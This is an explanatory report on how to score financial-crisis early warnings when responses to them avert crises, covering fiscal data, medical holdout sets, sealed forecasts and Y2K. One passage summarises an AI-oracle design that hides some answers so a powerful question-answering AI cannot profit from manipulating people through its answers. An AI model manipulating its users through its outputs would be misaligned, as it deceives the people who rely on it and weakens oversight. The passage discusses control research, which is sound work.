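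Finance ministries could not have acted on these particular signals, because the crisis database behind them dates from 2017. They could only react to other warnings or to the same worsening figures, and there is some evidence that they did. In a regression for 2007–15 that controls for inflation, elections, IMF support and other influences, consolidation was clearly more likely after a signal. By that estimate, a country with a 30 percent chance of consolidating would have a 48 percent chance after a signal. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant in a sample of only emerging and low-income countries, possibly because foreign aid weakens the incentive to act.

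The signals were also weak. A crisis followed 45 percent of them, but also 39 percent of the cases without a signal. Governments without a signal consolidated as often as those with one, so averted crises don't explain why the difference is so small. If the governments that consolidated in time would otherwise have had crises as often as those that didn't, the figures would rise to 63 and 56 percent, which are still only 7 points apart.

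### Whether acting after a signal helped

After a signal, 18 percent of governments that consolidated in time had a crisis, compared with 42 percent of those that never consolidated. In low-income countries, the figures were 43 and 75 percent. Most advanced economies with a signal avoided a crisis whether they consolidated or not.

Most of this difference disappears in the regressions, which control for inflation, the quality of government and other influences on crises, so it is weaker evidence that heeding a signal works than it first appears. A negative coefficient in the table means a lower risk of crisis than in a country with no signal and no consolidation.

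| | All countries | Countries outside the top quarter for quality of government |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation without a signal | −0.378 | −0.492 |
| Consolidation after a signal | 0.037 | −0.195 |
| Signal but no consolidation | 0.041 | −0.155 |

Only the coefficients in the first row are statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. In the abstract, Honda and colleagues report that consolidation reduces the likelihood of a crisis by up to about 60 percent in countries that act proactively. They report a statistically insignificant reduction of about 30 percent in countries that wait for a signal. Both figures match the right-hand column, which leaves out the best-governed countries. For all countries, the reduction is about 50 percent without a signal and zero after one.

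These percentages are reductions in the odds of a crisis, which are larger than the corresponding reductions in risk. If a country has a 40 percent risk of a crisis, cutting the odds by 57 percent (the exact figure behind "about 60") lowers the risk to 22 percent, a 44 percent reduction.

The 30 percent figure is also based on the wrong comparison for estimating the averted share. It compares governments that acted on a signal with governments that had no signal and did nothing. To find out whether acting helped, we need to compare them with governments that had a signal and didn't act. In the right-hand column, those governments had most of the same reduction (−0.155, compared with −0.195 for governments that acted). For all countries, the two coefficients are almost identical.

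In another version of the test, Honda and colleagues keep all the countries but let the effect of consolidation vary with the quality of government. In countries with weaker institutions, the difference between acting on a signal and ignoring it is about 0.26, enough to lower a 42 percent risk to 32 percent.

All of these estimates are imprecise. If the errors in the two coefficients for all countries are independent, the results are compatible with consolidation lowering a 42 percent risk to 23 percent or raising it to 63 percent. The regression therefore rules out only very large effects and doesn't show that acting on a signal is useless.

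### Who consolidates, and what counts as a crisis

Governments in the most danger may be the most likely to act, which would hide the benefit of acting. Suppose ten governments face a 70 percent risk of a crisis and halve it to 35 percent by consolidating, while ten others face a 30 percent risk and do nothing. The first group would still have more crises on average, so consolidation would appear to do harm.

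The results for larger consolidations fit this explanation. The coefficient rises from −0.063 for consolidations of at least 0.5 percent of GDP after a signal to 0.037 for those of at least 1.5 percent and 0.251 for those of at least 3 percent, but none of these estimates is statistically significant. If countries in deeper trouble cut their deficits more, this pattern would be expected even if every cut helped. Honda and colleagues suggest instead that large consolidations take longer and may come too late, and that rushing them can be self-defeating.

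They try to control for differences in danger by including the size of the adjustment that IMF economists expected each country to make. They also relate crises to consolidations from one to three years earlier, so that the crisis can't have caused the consolidation. But they acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem, because a government may consolidate when it sees a crisis coming. They had no event that pushed some governments to consolidate for reasons unrelated to the risk of a crisis, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison.

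Other biases make consolidation look more effective than it is. A competent government with a stable majority finds it easier to cut the deficit and would probably have fewer crises anyway. A commodity boom can improve the budget without any government decision, and the cyclical adjustment may not remove all of that improvement. When Honda and colleagues repeated the test with the unadjusted budget balance, they again found that acting on a signal had no significant effect.

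The study counts large-scale IMF support as a crisis, which makes responses to warnings look less effective at preventing defaults than they were. Suppose a government heeds a signal, agrees a large IMF loan, cuts its deficit and never misses a payment. The study records a failed or late consolidation and counts the signal as a hit. This could affect many cases, since IMF support made consolidation more likely in the study's regression.

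A yes-or-no definition also leaves out crises that a response made milder. Honda and colleagues mention this possibility, but they emphasise timing. A signal two years ahead may leave a government too little time to respond, so they advise countries to build up reserves in good years instead of waiting for a warning.

*When do we repair the roof?* (Honda, Tapsoba and Issifou, 2022), the journal version, repeats in its abstract that proactive countries reduced their likelihood of a crisis by up to 60 percent. The abstract omits the earlier figure of 30 percent for countries that act after a signal, and puts more emphasis on institutions that would encourage governments to act early. The 30 percent was already a weak result, though its omission from the abstract isn't a retraction.

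### Hungary and Turkey in 2008

Individual cases can show whether a response came early enough to avert a crisis. Bussière describes Hungary and Turkey as false alarms in his 2008 test because his old model predicted more pressure on their currencies than they experienced between September and December that year.

| | Predicted pressure | Actual pressure | Current account deficit, share of GDP | Short-term debt, share of reserves |
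|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4% | 102% |
| Turkey | 27.4 | 19.5 | 8.2% | 89% |

Pressure in both countries was above the 19-economy average of 13.7. An alarm system that flagged the countries with the highest predictions would probably have scored two hits.

In late October 2008, the IMF, the European Union and the World Bank also agreed on a rescue package of about $25 billion for Hungary. The loan may partly explain why pressure was 8.2 points lower than predicted, but it was a response to the crisis and not to an early warning, since it came about halfway through the four months, when Hungary was already under market pressure. Because the measure counts lost reserves, any money that the central bank added to its reserves would also have lowered it directly, whether or not investors had calmed down.

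Turkey received no such loan that autumn, yet its pressure was 7.9 points lower than predicted, so something other than a rescue can evidently produce a gap of this size. The most likely explanation is ordinary prediction error. Hungary and Turkey had the two highest predictions of the 19, and an imperfect model's most extreme predictions usually overshoot. Hungary is 6.7 points and Turkey 4.5 points below a line fitted to actual pressure against predicted pressure, and both gaps are smaller than the typical error of almost 10 points.

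The same event can also be scored in opposite ways. Bussière counts the over-prediction for Hungary as a false alarm. But under the definition Honda and colleagues use, a loan of that size makes 2008 a crisis year, so any signal two years earlier counts as a hit.

For the whole sample, Bussière reports a slope close to 1, but he gets it by fitting predicted pressure to actual pressure. When actual pressure is fitted to predicted pressure instead, each extra point of predicted pressure goes with only 0.35 points of actual pressure. In Woodford's terms, where the slope is 1 − k, this could mean that policy offset 65 percent of the danger.

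That would give policy far too much credit, because a model fitted to one set of crises nearly always does worse on the next. Much of the result also depends on Venezuela, which had a very low predicted pressure and by far the lowest actual pressure. Without it, the correlation between predicted and actual pressure falls from about 0.6 to 0.4, and the slope falls to 0.21. With 18 or 19 countries and one very unusual year, the test can't distinguish offsetting from a poor fit.

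### Warnings that officials were using

The IMF began tracking several currency-crisis models in 1999, so their later record comes from a period when officials could see the warnings as they arrived. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) found that one long-horizon model did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on a second long-horizon model was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly.

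If heeded warnings were the main reason for poor scores, one would expect the opposite pattern, because a long-horizon warning gives a government more time to prevent the crisis and so should be followed by one less often than a short-horizon warning. Four models are too few to settle this, and they differed in more than their horizons. Still, a high averted share would have made it hard for the best long-horizon model to beat guesswork, so the share for its signals was probably not close to 1.

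Averted crises are an even weaker excuse when a system is criticised for failing to foresee crises, because heeding a warning doesn't create any new missed crises. GAO's *International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by the US Congress's auditors, criticised the IMF's early warning system and economic forecasts for not anticipating earlier crises well.

Researchers can also simulate what a policy would have done. In *Early Warning Indicators of Economic Crises*, Babecký, Havránek and colleagues (2011) did this with data from 40 developed countries and concluded that some central bank tools, including reserves, could help make crises less frequent. This supports the idea that responses can work. But the simulation relies on past relations, which may change when policy changes (the Lucas critique), and it doesn't show how often governments used these tools because of a warning.

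Europe's housing warnings are closer to the kind this report examines, because officials published them and named the countries. In November 2016, the European Systemic Risk Board warned eight countries, including Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands, about risks from housing and household debt. Swedish house prices were even higher by early 2022. They then fell sharply as interest rates rose, but no banking crisis followed.

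The Swedish warning could have been self-negating, but the timing of the rules makes this hard to establish. Sweden capped new mortgages at 85 percent of a home's value in 2010 and introduced compulsory repayments for many borrowers in June 2016, five months before the warning. Only the tightening of the repayment rule in 2018 could have been a response to the warning, and regulators might have done that anyway. Calling this an averted crisis would also require evidence that Swedish banks would have failed when prices fell if households had borrowed more. The warning described a medium-term vulnerability and set no date for a crisis, so it is also unclear when it should count as a false alarm.

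### How large the averted share could be

Only the fiscal data here allow a rough calculation. Every 100 signals were followed by 45 crises, and 39 governments consolidated in time, though 7 of those 39 had a crisis anyway. The share of crises averted depends on how many of the 39 would have had one if they hadn't acted.

| Assumption about the 39 governments | Crises averted | Averted share (q) |
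|---|---|---|
| Consolidation made no difference | 0 | 0% |
| 42 percent would have had a crisis, like governments that never consolidated | 9 | 17% |
| 63 percent would have had a crisis, like all governments that didn't consolidate in time | 18 | 28% |
| All of them would have had a crisis | 32 | 41% |

Apart from the question of who chooses to consolidate, the 17 percent is probably too low and the 28 percent too high. The lower figure leaves out the 22 governments that failed to act before a crisis began and consolidated only afterward. The higher figure includes them, but some of their crises may have come too soon for any government to consolidate first.

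The 41 percent figure is a ceiling only if no response except large consolidations worked and the study defines a crisis correctly. If a quarter of the 45 recorded crises were IMF loans that prevented a default, the ceiling rises to 56 percent. Counting smaller budget cuts, or measures such as replacing short-term debt with longer loans, could raise it further.

The share attributable to warnings is smaller, because some governments would have consolidated without one. If danger signs raise the chance of consolidation from 30 to 48 percent, as the regression implies, they account for about three in eight of the consolidations that follow. This lowers the two middle estimates to roughly 6 and 11 percent. Even these lower estimates count reactions to the underlying figures as reactions to the warning.

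For fiscal crises, the evidence is consistent with an averted share from zero to about 40 percent, or somewhat more if many IMF rescues prevented defaults. Shares between 5 and 30 percent are the most plausible. No comparable estimate exists for currency and banking crises, and the little evidence available suggests only that the share wasn't close to 100 percent.

A share in this range changes a warner's record moderately. If nobody had responded, a crisis would have followed 55 percent of the fiscal signals with q at 17 percent, and 63 percent with q at 28 percent, instead of 45 percent. Between a sixth and a third of the 55 false alarms would be averted crises. At least 23 of the 55 involved no consolidation, so anyone defending those warnings would have to point to some other response.

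If half of the High-Risk ratings in the IMF and World Bank's framework for low-income countries would have led to distress without a response, then responses must have prevented 90 percent of those cases, which is also well above the range. Honda and colleagues found a drop from 75 to 43 percent in low-income countries. That is a reduction of 43 percent, and it assumes that every government acted and that consolidation explains the whole difference. The two studies define distress differently, so the comparison is loose, but to reach 90 percent, responses would have to work about twice as well as they appear to in the fiscal data.

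## Ways to score an alarm against what would have happened

The estimates for fiscal crises are so wide because nobody knows how many of the governments that cut their deficits would otherwise have had a crisis. Counterfactual scoring judges a warning by what would have happened without the response to it, so an averted crisis counts in the warner's favour. Nobody can observe that outcome, so a scorer has to estimate it, and each method depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

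### Counting near misses

The simplest method is to widen the definition of a crisis. Edison's index of currency pressure already counts some attacks that the central bank repelled by spending its reserves. But it may miss attacks repelled with high interest rates, and it does miss cases where a government arranged a loan early enough to discourage an attack. If the government devalues instead, the index may record the devaluation as a crisis, and the warning then counts as a hit because of the response to it.

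Casu, Clare and Saleh (2016) built a system in *FLEWS* that predicts near-crises in banking, partly to give policymakers more time to act. They used data on 30 OECD countries from 1980 to 2007. A country has a near-crisis in any year when its banks' capitalisation rises or falls by more than half a percentage point, their income before provisions falls by half a point relative to their balance sheets, or that income is below 0.05 percent of their balance sheets. This definition gives 232 near-crisis country-years, or 27 percent of the total, compared with 135 crisis country-years (15.5 percent) in earlier studies.

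The count of near-crisis years depends heavily on the cut-offs. Casu and colleagues found 127 when they doubled the cut-offs and 509 when they reduced them to a fifth. With the loosest cut-offs, picking years at random would be right 59 percent of the time, so a high share of correct alarms would mean little.

The rule also counts a rise in capital as a sign of trouble, and this criterion alone picks out 115 country-years. A rise can follow a rescue, but it can also mean that banks heeded a warning, in which case the rule scores the warning as correct because banks responded to it. Near-crises also differ from crises in more than severity. Mexico had 18 crisis years and 6 near-crisis years, while Iceland had 5 crisis years and 22 near-crisis years. A system that predicts near-crises well may therefore not be good at detecting the danger of a full crisis.

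In 2013 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, calibrated its models to predict a vulnerable state, in which a suitable trigger could cause a banking crisis. This allows for countries that were vulnerable but avoided a crisis because no trigger occurred. To score the models, however, someone has to decide which countries were vulnerable.

*Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (2014), a European Systemic Risk Board study, left a similar decision to experts. It started from a research database of banking crises in the 28 EU countries between 1970 and 2012. Its Expert Group removed crises that were not systemic or had no link to a domestic credit cycle, then added periods in which domestic credit developments could well have caused a systemic crisis "had it not been for policy action or an external event". The study calls these would-be crises and codes them the same way as crises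 that happened. Together, the two kinds total 33 episodes in 22 countries.

This rule is broader than the definition of an averted crisis, because it also counts countries that escaped through luck. Counting them is fair to the warner if the danger was real, but the data then can't show how many crises policy prevented. "Could well have" is also a weak test. A country with a 40 percent risk of a crisis might pass it. If the experts recoded ten such countries, they would add ten crises to the record, when we would expect only about four.

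A more serious weakness is that the rule tells the experts to look for credit booms, and the study then tests how well credit indicators predict the episodes the experts identify. Wherever credit grew quickly without a crisis, an expert has a reason to add a would-be crisis, which then counts as another hit for the credit indicator. Judges who saw evidence on banks' losses and on policy, but not the indicator being tested, would produce a more independent record. They could also give a probability instead of a yes or no.

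### Scoring warnings that have a condition

A warner can avoid the need for such judges by making the forecast conditional on nobody acting. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide prediction platform, recommends phrasing forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ...", partly because people lose trust in a platform whose predictions repeatedly fail. A scorer then leaves out the cases in which somebody acted and checks the forecast against the rest.

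This only works if the condition is precise. *Performative paternalism* discusses models that forecast how many critical care beds a country would need during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were supposed to react to these forecasts, but the public could also react in ways the modellers hadn't anticipated, such as by following social distancing rules more closely as conditions worsened. A forecast of what happens "if the government adds no restrictions" could still be scored in that case, even though people had responded to the warning. Similarly, in finance, lenders can withdraw their money or a central bank can borrow reserves while the government does nothing.

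The opposite problem is a condition so broad that it never holds. The warning "Unless policymakers take appropriate measures, a crisis is likely" can't be proved wrong, because policymakers nearly always take some measure and the warner can call it appropriate afterwards.

Even with a precise condition, the cases left for scoring may be unusual. In an invented example, an agency gives each of 50 countries a 60 percent chance of a crisis within two years unless it devalues. That is right on average, but 25 of the countries have an 80 percent risk and the other 25 have a 40 percent risk. Of the higher-risk countries, 22 devalue, compared with 8 of the others. That leaves 3 countries with an 80 percent risk and 17 with a 40 percent risk, so about 9 crises should be expected in the 20 cases, or 46 percent. The agency seems to have exaggerated because most of the countries in greater danger took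 its advice and so can't be scored.

Forecasting the risk under each option would let the scorer use more of the data. If the agency puts the risk at 60 percent without a devaluation and 15 percent with one, the scorer can test one of the two forecasts in every country. But the scorer can still test each forecast only in the countries that chose that option.

### Comparing heeded and ignored signals

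A scorer can correct for who responded by comparing countries in similar danger. The next invented example divides 170 signals by how severe the danger looked at the time.

| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| Governments acted | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Governments did nothing | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Crises where governments did nothing | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Crises despite action | | | 20 |

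In the observed record, 40 of the 170 signals (24 percent) came before a crisis. Of the 60 signals that governments ignored, 20 (33 percent) did. Scoring only the ignored signals is the calculation for a conditional warning, and it has the same bias, because governments acted on most of the severe signals and 50 of the 60 they ignored were mild.

To correct for this, the scorer assumes that the severe cases in which governments acted were as dangerous as the severe cases in which they didn't, and makes the same assumption for the mild ones:

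would-be crises = 70 × 8/10 + 100 × 12/50 = 56 + 24 = 80

The corrected share is 80 out of 170, or 47 percent, because each ignored severe signal counts as seven signals and each ignored mild one as two. Only 40 crises happened, so responses averted the other 40, provided that no response caused a crisis. These counts match the earlier example of a good system with half its warnings heeded. We couldn't tell that system from a weaker one that everyone ignored using the crisis table alone, but we can if we also know who acted and how much danger they faced.

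The correction relies on very few cases. If one of the eight severe crises hadn't happened, the estimate would fall from 47 to 43 percent. Eight crises in ten cases are compatible with a risk of about 50 to 94 percent, and that uncertainty alone puts the corrected share between 34 and 53 percent.

If governments had acted on all 70 severe signals, there would be no ignored ones to compare them with. The mild cases would still imply 24 would-be crises, but the severe ones could add between 0 and 70, so the share could be between 14 and 55 percent. The number of prevented crises therefore becomes harder to estimate as governments act more consistently on severe signals.

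The method also fails if the scorer can't observe severity. Without the division into severe and mild, the scorer has only the 33 percent from the ignored signals, which implies 57 would-be crises and only 17 averted ones. A crude measure of severity causes a weaker version of this problem. A finance ministry may know that a large bank is hiding losses and act on that, while the scorer sees only a mild signal.

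The bias can also favour the warner. Weak governments may be more likely both to ignore a signal and to have a crisis, which seems plausible in the IMF's fiscal data. If the countries in each group that ignored the signal were twice as crisis-prone as those that acted, the example would have 50 would-be crises instead of 80, and responses would have averted 10 instead of 40.

| Method | Would-be crises among 170 signals | Share of signals |
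|---|---|---|
| Observed crises only | 40 | 24% |
| Ignored signals only | 57 | 33% |
| Corrected for severity | 80 | 47% |
| Corrected, with ignored countries twice as dangerous | 50 | 29% |
| Mild group corrected, every severe signal heeded | 24 to 94 | 14% to 55% |

With many measures of danger, a researcher can't divide countries into a few groups and would instead match them by an estimated probability. In *The art of averting financial crises*, Babych (2013) proposed a similar approach, matching hits with false alarms that seemed likely to lead to the same type of crisis, then comparing the strength and timing of their signals and any policy response. She also planned to include periods when one indicator signalled strongly but the overall system didn't, possibly because policymakers had acted early.

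Babych's proposal is a conference abstract that gives expected findings but no results. She expected the warnings before non-crises to be stronger, earlier and easier for institutions to manage. If stronger signals did lead to fewer crises, that would hint that the responses worked. But her matching starts from whether a crisis happened, and a false alarm that closely resembles a correct one could mean either that a response averted the crisis or that the country was lucky. To estimate what share of false alarms were averted crises, a researcher has to match countries that responded with countries that didn't, then compare how often each group had a crisis.

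### What hospitals have tried

Medical researchers have worked on this problem more than economists have, and they have far more cases. Liley and colleagues, who showed how a re-estimated risk score can swing back and forth, also discuss remedies, including collecting more data on what changed after a warning. In their example, a drug raises the risk of an emergency hospital admission. Doctors learn this from a risk score and take patients off the drug. If statisticians then compare the original prescriptions with later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is. They can avoid this error by recording prescriptions again after the doctors have acted.

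A financial scorer could do the same with short-term debt. If a government heeds a warning and refinances half of its short-term debt with longer loans, the scorer should relate later crises to the short-term debt that remained. But many responses don't appear in any indicator, such as a private promise of support from another central bank. Lowering a risk factor may also have a different effect from starting with a low one, as Liley and colleagues point out.

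Their second remedy is to fix the response to each level of risk in advance, so that statisticians know what doctors did. A hospital that did this might need approval for the whole procedure as a medical device. Financial supervisors have resisted similar rules, such as mechanically following the credit gap's formula.

A third remedy, the holdout set, avoids modelling the response. The hospital doesn't calculate scores for a randomly chosen group of patients, so doctors treat them as they would have without a score. Statisticians then use only this group to update the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but has small risks of its own, so doctors use the score to decide who should take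 it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that it isn't enough to use patients who received a score but no treatment. A doctor who sees a high score and doesn't treat the patient usually has a reason, such as other evidence that the patient is healthy. This is an argument against treating ignored crisis signals as a random sample.

A holdout set measures the risk without the warning, not the risk if everyone does nothing. Some pregnant women without a risk score still get aspirin because their doctors are worried about them, and some governments without a signal still cut their deficits. The risk without the warning is the right baseline for scoring it, because the warner shouldn't get credit for precautions people would have taken anyway.

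Patients in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, but if there are too few of them, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else. Suppose going without a score does 1 unit of harm to each held-out patient, and errors in a score trained on n patients do 25/n units of harm to each of the others. The holdout that minimizes total harm is then about 500 for 10,000 patients, or 5 percent, and about 69 for 190 countries, or 36 percent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, total harm grows more slowly than the population, so a population 1,000 times as large has about 100 times the harm. This makes holdouts attractive for a national health service but much less so for a system that covers only countries.

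In a silent trial, a related design, a hospital runs a new model on all its patients for a limited time but doesn't show the results to anyone who treats them. This tests the model before anyone can respond to it, but can't show how it performs years later, when treatments have changed. Economists unintentionally do something similar when they test a new warning model on old data.

### Accurate models that do harm

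Even a perfect measure of accuracy wouldn't show whether a warning helped. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (*Patterns*, 2025) demonstrates this with a hypothetical cancer clinic that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The clinic builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

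Suppose that when the clinic treated everyone, 60 percent of patients with slow tumours and 40 percent of those with fast ones survived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60 percent for slow tumours and falls to 20 percent for fast ones. The model now separates the two groups better because its use has harmed the patients it had marked as likely to die.

To interpret a change in a model's performance, a scorer also has to know what people did before the model arrived. If officials used to do nothing and now act only on the highest risks, worse separation between safe and unsafe cases is a sign that acting helps, but if they used to act everywhere, it is a sign that the new policy does harm. For example, a supervisor might require extra capital from all banks and then, after adopting a model, only from banks that the model flags. If unflagged banks then start to fail, the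 model separates safe from unsafe banks less well. The proof covers only two groups of patients and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike, so real cases may be harder to interpret.

The same paper proves a result about calibrated models, whose 60 percent forecasts come true 60 percent of the time. If a model was calibrated before anyone used it to make decisions and stays calibrated afterwards, then either its use didn't change what people did, or the changes didn't affect the outcome. A warning system that was accurate on old data and is equally accurate after its launch therefore hasn't prevented anything. The self-consistent forecast of 41 percent discussed earlier doesn't contradict this, because it would have been too low before officials began to respond.

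Hits need counterfactual scoring as much as false alarms do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies artificial lung support to patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. Without it, their survival may get even worse. If the technology improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out, because it never tries treating them with it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds cases in which the prediction changes how the outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. If doctors stop treatment because of a prediction and the patient dies, they can't learn from the death whether the prediction was right, even if the patient would have died anyway. A default is equally hard to interpret if lenders had read a warning and refused to renew their loans.

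The paper on harmful models recommends a trial in which randomly chosen doctors or hospitals get the model and the others don't. The difference in patients' outcomes then shows whether the model helps. A body that warns governments could run the same kind of trial, but it would have few countries to divide between the two groups.

### Comparing countries on either side of the threshold

A warning system with a threshold creates a rough experiment without anyone withholding alarms on purpose. Countries just above the threshold get an alarm and countries just below it don't, although they are in almost the same danger. A difference in crises between the two groups should therefore be the effect of the alarm.

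For instance, if 14 of 40 countries just below the threshold have a crisis, compared with 8 of 40 just above it, the alarm seems to have averted about 6 of 14 would-be crises. That difference could easily be due to chance. With the same percentages, the result would be significant at the usual 5 percent level only with almost 70 countries on each side.

The comparison also fails if governments can adjust their readings. A government that improves its figures to stay just below the threshold may be better organised, or more dishonest, than one that ends up just above it. The comparison works only if officials react to the alarm itself and not just to the underlying number, but a finance minister may worry as much about a reading of 49 as about one of 50. The result applies only to countries near the threshold. An alarm could make no difference to them and still prevent many crises in countries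 far above it.

The Basel III buffer guide doesn't create a suitable jump, because the buffer rises gradually from zero once the credit gap passes 2 percentage points. A country with a gap of 2.1 points has a guide buffer of only 0.03 percent, so its banks are in almost the same position as banks in a country with a gap of 1.9.

### Sealed forecasts

If a warning is kept secret, nobody can respond to it, so the observed outcome is what would have happened without the warning. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues used this approach at ETH Zurich in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2009). They looked for assets whose prices were growing faster than exponentially, which they regard as a sign of a bubble, and forecast when each bubble would end. At first they published only a digital fingerprint of each forecast document, a code calculated from the text that would change if anyone altered a single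 letter. About six months later they published the documents, and anyone could check them against the codes.

Sornette and colleagues gave liability, ethics and speculation as reasons for delaying the release of their forecasts. They also promised to reveal every forecast, so that they couldn't report only the successes. In the first round, they found that Brazilian shares and gold changed course within the forecast periods. A European corporate bond index had done so just before the forecast date, and cotton showed no clear change. A second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), had seven diagnoses, four of them with end dates.

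A sealed forecast still needs a rule for scoring it. Sornette and colleagues admitted that, ideally, they would have defined success beforehand. In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) diagnosed 27 bubbles and later graded the results themselves on a scale from −1 to 1, which they called "somewhat subjective". They gave 24 diagnoses the top grade. Most of the assets had a major correction within three days of the last prices they had used, so the 27 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 27 independent ones.

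A sealed forecast solves the problem of averted crises only if the forecaster doesn't share the concern in any other way. If a central bank seals its alarm but tells the finance ministry about the same concern, it has given a confidential warning that the ministry could act on. A sealed forecast also helps nobody during the test, unlike a holdout.

### Scoring only the hidden answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to publish most forecasts and still reward a forecaster for predicting what would happen if the forecast were not published. The method was designed for a powerful question-answering AI that might otherwise manipulate people through its answers. Before anyone reads an answer, the system has a small chance of hiding it. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the AI. If people see the answer, the AI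 gets no reward, whatever happens.

Since only the hidden answers affect its reward, the AI does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads them. It doesn't know which answers the system will hide, so it has to give the same kind of answer every time. In the earlier example of a country with a 60 percent risk if nobody responds, a forecaster under this scheme would announce 60 percent. The risk in the published cases would fall to 31 percent, but that wouldn't lower the forecaster's score. The forecaster would have no incentive to cause a panic or to tone down a warning.

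Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the published prediction was 6, it made 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden. Its published predictions continued to miss, as intended, because they were estimates of what the profit would have been if nobody had seen them.

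The method requires a question with a clear answer, and people must not get the same warning from another source while the alarm is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one AI's answer and then asking a second AI the same question, because the first AI would then be predicting what happens after people read the second AI's answer. This is a serious obstacle in finance. If the IMF hides an alarm about a country's falling reserves, a rating agency may notice the same fall and publish its own warning.

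*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the AI plans its answer in a model of the world where nobody sees it, then gives that answer to its real users. Nobody is left without a warning, but if the model is wrong about what happens without one, there are no cases in which the answer was withheld to reveal the mistake.

### The price of a withheld alarm

If responses avert half of the would-be crises in the 170-signal example, randomly hiding 5 percent of the signals would leave eight or nine countries without a warning and cause about two extra crises. So few cases would hardly narrow the estimate. To get 50 hidden signals, the agency would have to hide 29 percent of them and accept about twelve extra crises. If crises then followed 47 percent of the hidden signals, the result would still be compatible with a true share anywhere from 33 to 61 percent. Given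 what the Asian crisis cost Indonesia and Thailand, any finance ministry is unlikely to accept that trade-off.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) defend medical holdouts in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They argue that if nobody is held out, the score will eventually become inaccurate and all patients will suffer. They add that patients without a score can still have every treatment, since their doctors lack only one piece of information. However, they think a holdout may be wrong, even if the patients volunteer, when going without a score could cause serious harm.

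The second argument partly carries over to crises, because a government without an alarm can still see its own reserves and debts. The first is weaker, because there are so few countries that better warnings later may not make up for the crises the test allows. A financial crisis can also spread to countries outside the test.

It is also unclear who could consent, since a government can't easily agree to go without warnings on behalf of everyone who would lose a job in a crisis. Governments that did volunteer would probably be those that felt safe, so their record would be a poor guide to countries in danger. Chislett and colleagues describe the same bias among patients, and so prefer random selection on statistical grounds. They also consider withholding the score from whole hospitals or regions, which treats neighbours equally but makes patients' care depend on where they live. For financial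 crises, withholding warnings from whole regions would keep some of the spillovers within one group, but there would be only a handful of regions to compare.

Official bodies already keep some warnings from the public for fear of frightening markets, but they learn little from this because they choose which warnings to withhold. If they used a lottery when they were unsure whether to publish, they could compare outcomes between published and confidential warnings. This would test the effect of publication rather than of the warning itself, because the governments concerned would still be warned privately.

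Sealing a new model's forecasts also does little harm, because few governments would act on an unproven model anyway. Its designers could deposit two or three years of forecasts and a precise definition of success with an independent body before anyone used the model for policy. If the model then did well, sealing further alarms would do more harm, since governments would have a reason to act on them.

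## When "the warning worked" is a fair defence

A forecaster can say that people listened if the predicted disaster doesn't arrive, and that they didn't listen enough if it does. Because this defence fits both outcomes, it risks making warnings impossible to prove wrong. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) describes how this affected organisations preparing their computers for the year 2000. People who argued for checking everything took little risk, because they could credit the checks if nothing broke. People who argued for waiting would get modest thanks for the money saved, and the blame if anything failed.

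There is a limit to what the defence can achieve, though. Suppose a minister thinks a warning has an even chance of being right, acts on it, and sees no crisis. If there was no danger, calm was certain. If the danger was real, calm had a probability of q, the averted share. The minister should now believe the warning with probability

q/(1 + q)

This is 47 percent if q is 0.9, and 9 percent if q is 0.1. Even a perfect response leaves it at 50 percent, where it started. Calm therefore never counts in favour of a warning. At most, a strong response stops calm from counting against the warning, so a warner who wants more credit needs other evidence.

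Rejecting the defence outright would be no better, because warners could then keep a good record only if everyone ignored them. The three disputed alarms below come from outside finance, and the same four questions apply to each. Was the response large enough and early enough to prevent the disaster? Did places that responded less fare worse? Did signs of the danger appear along the way? Did the warner say beforehand what would count as failure?

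### The year-2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, people feared that power, banking and transport systems would fail when the date changed. *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*, the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000), puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, although Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, warns that the evidence for them is poor. Hundreds of faults followed the date change, but none caused serious disruption.

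The repair work did uncover dangerous faults. Thomas gives a long list, though he led this work internationally for the consultancy Deloitte and so has a stake in the work's reputation. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. BP told its consultants that one error found on its oil platforms justified the whole programme. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Tests like Chrysler's are unusually good evidence because they show what would have happened without repairs.

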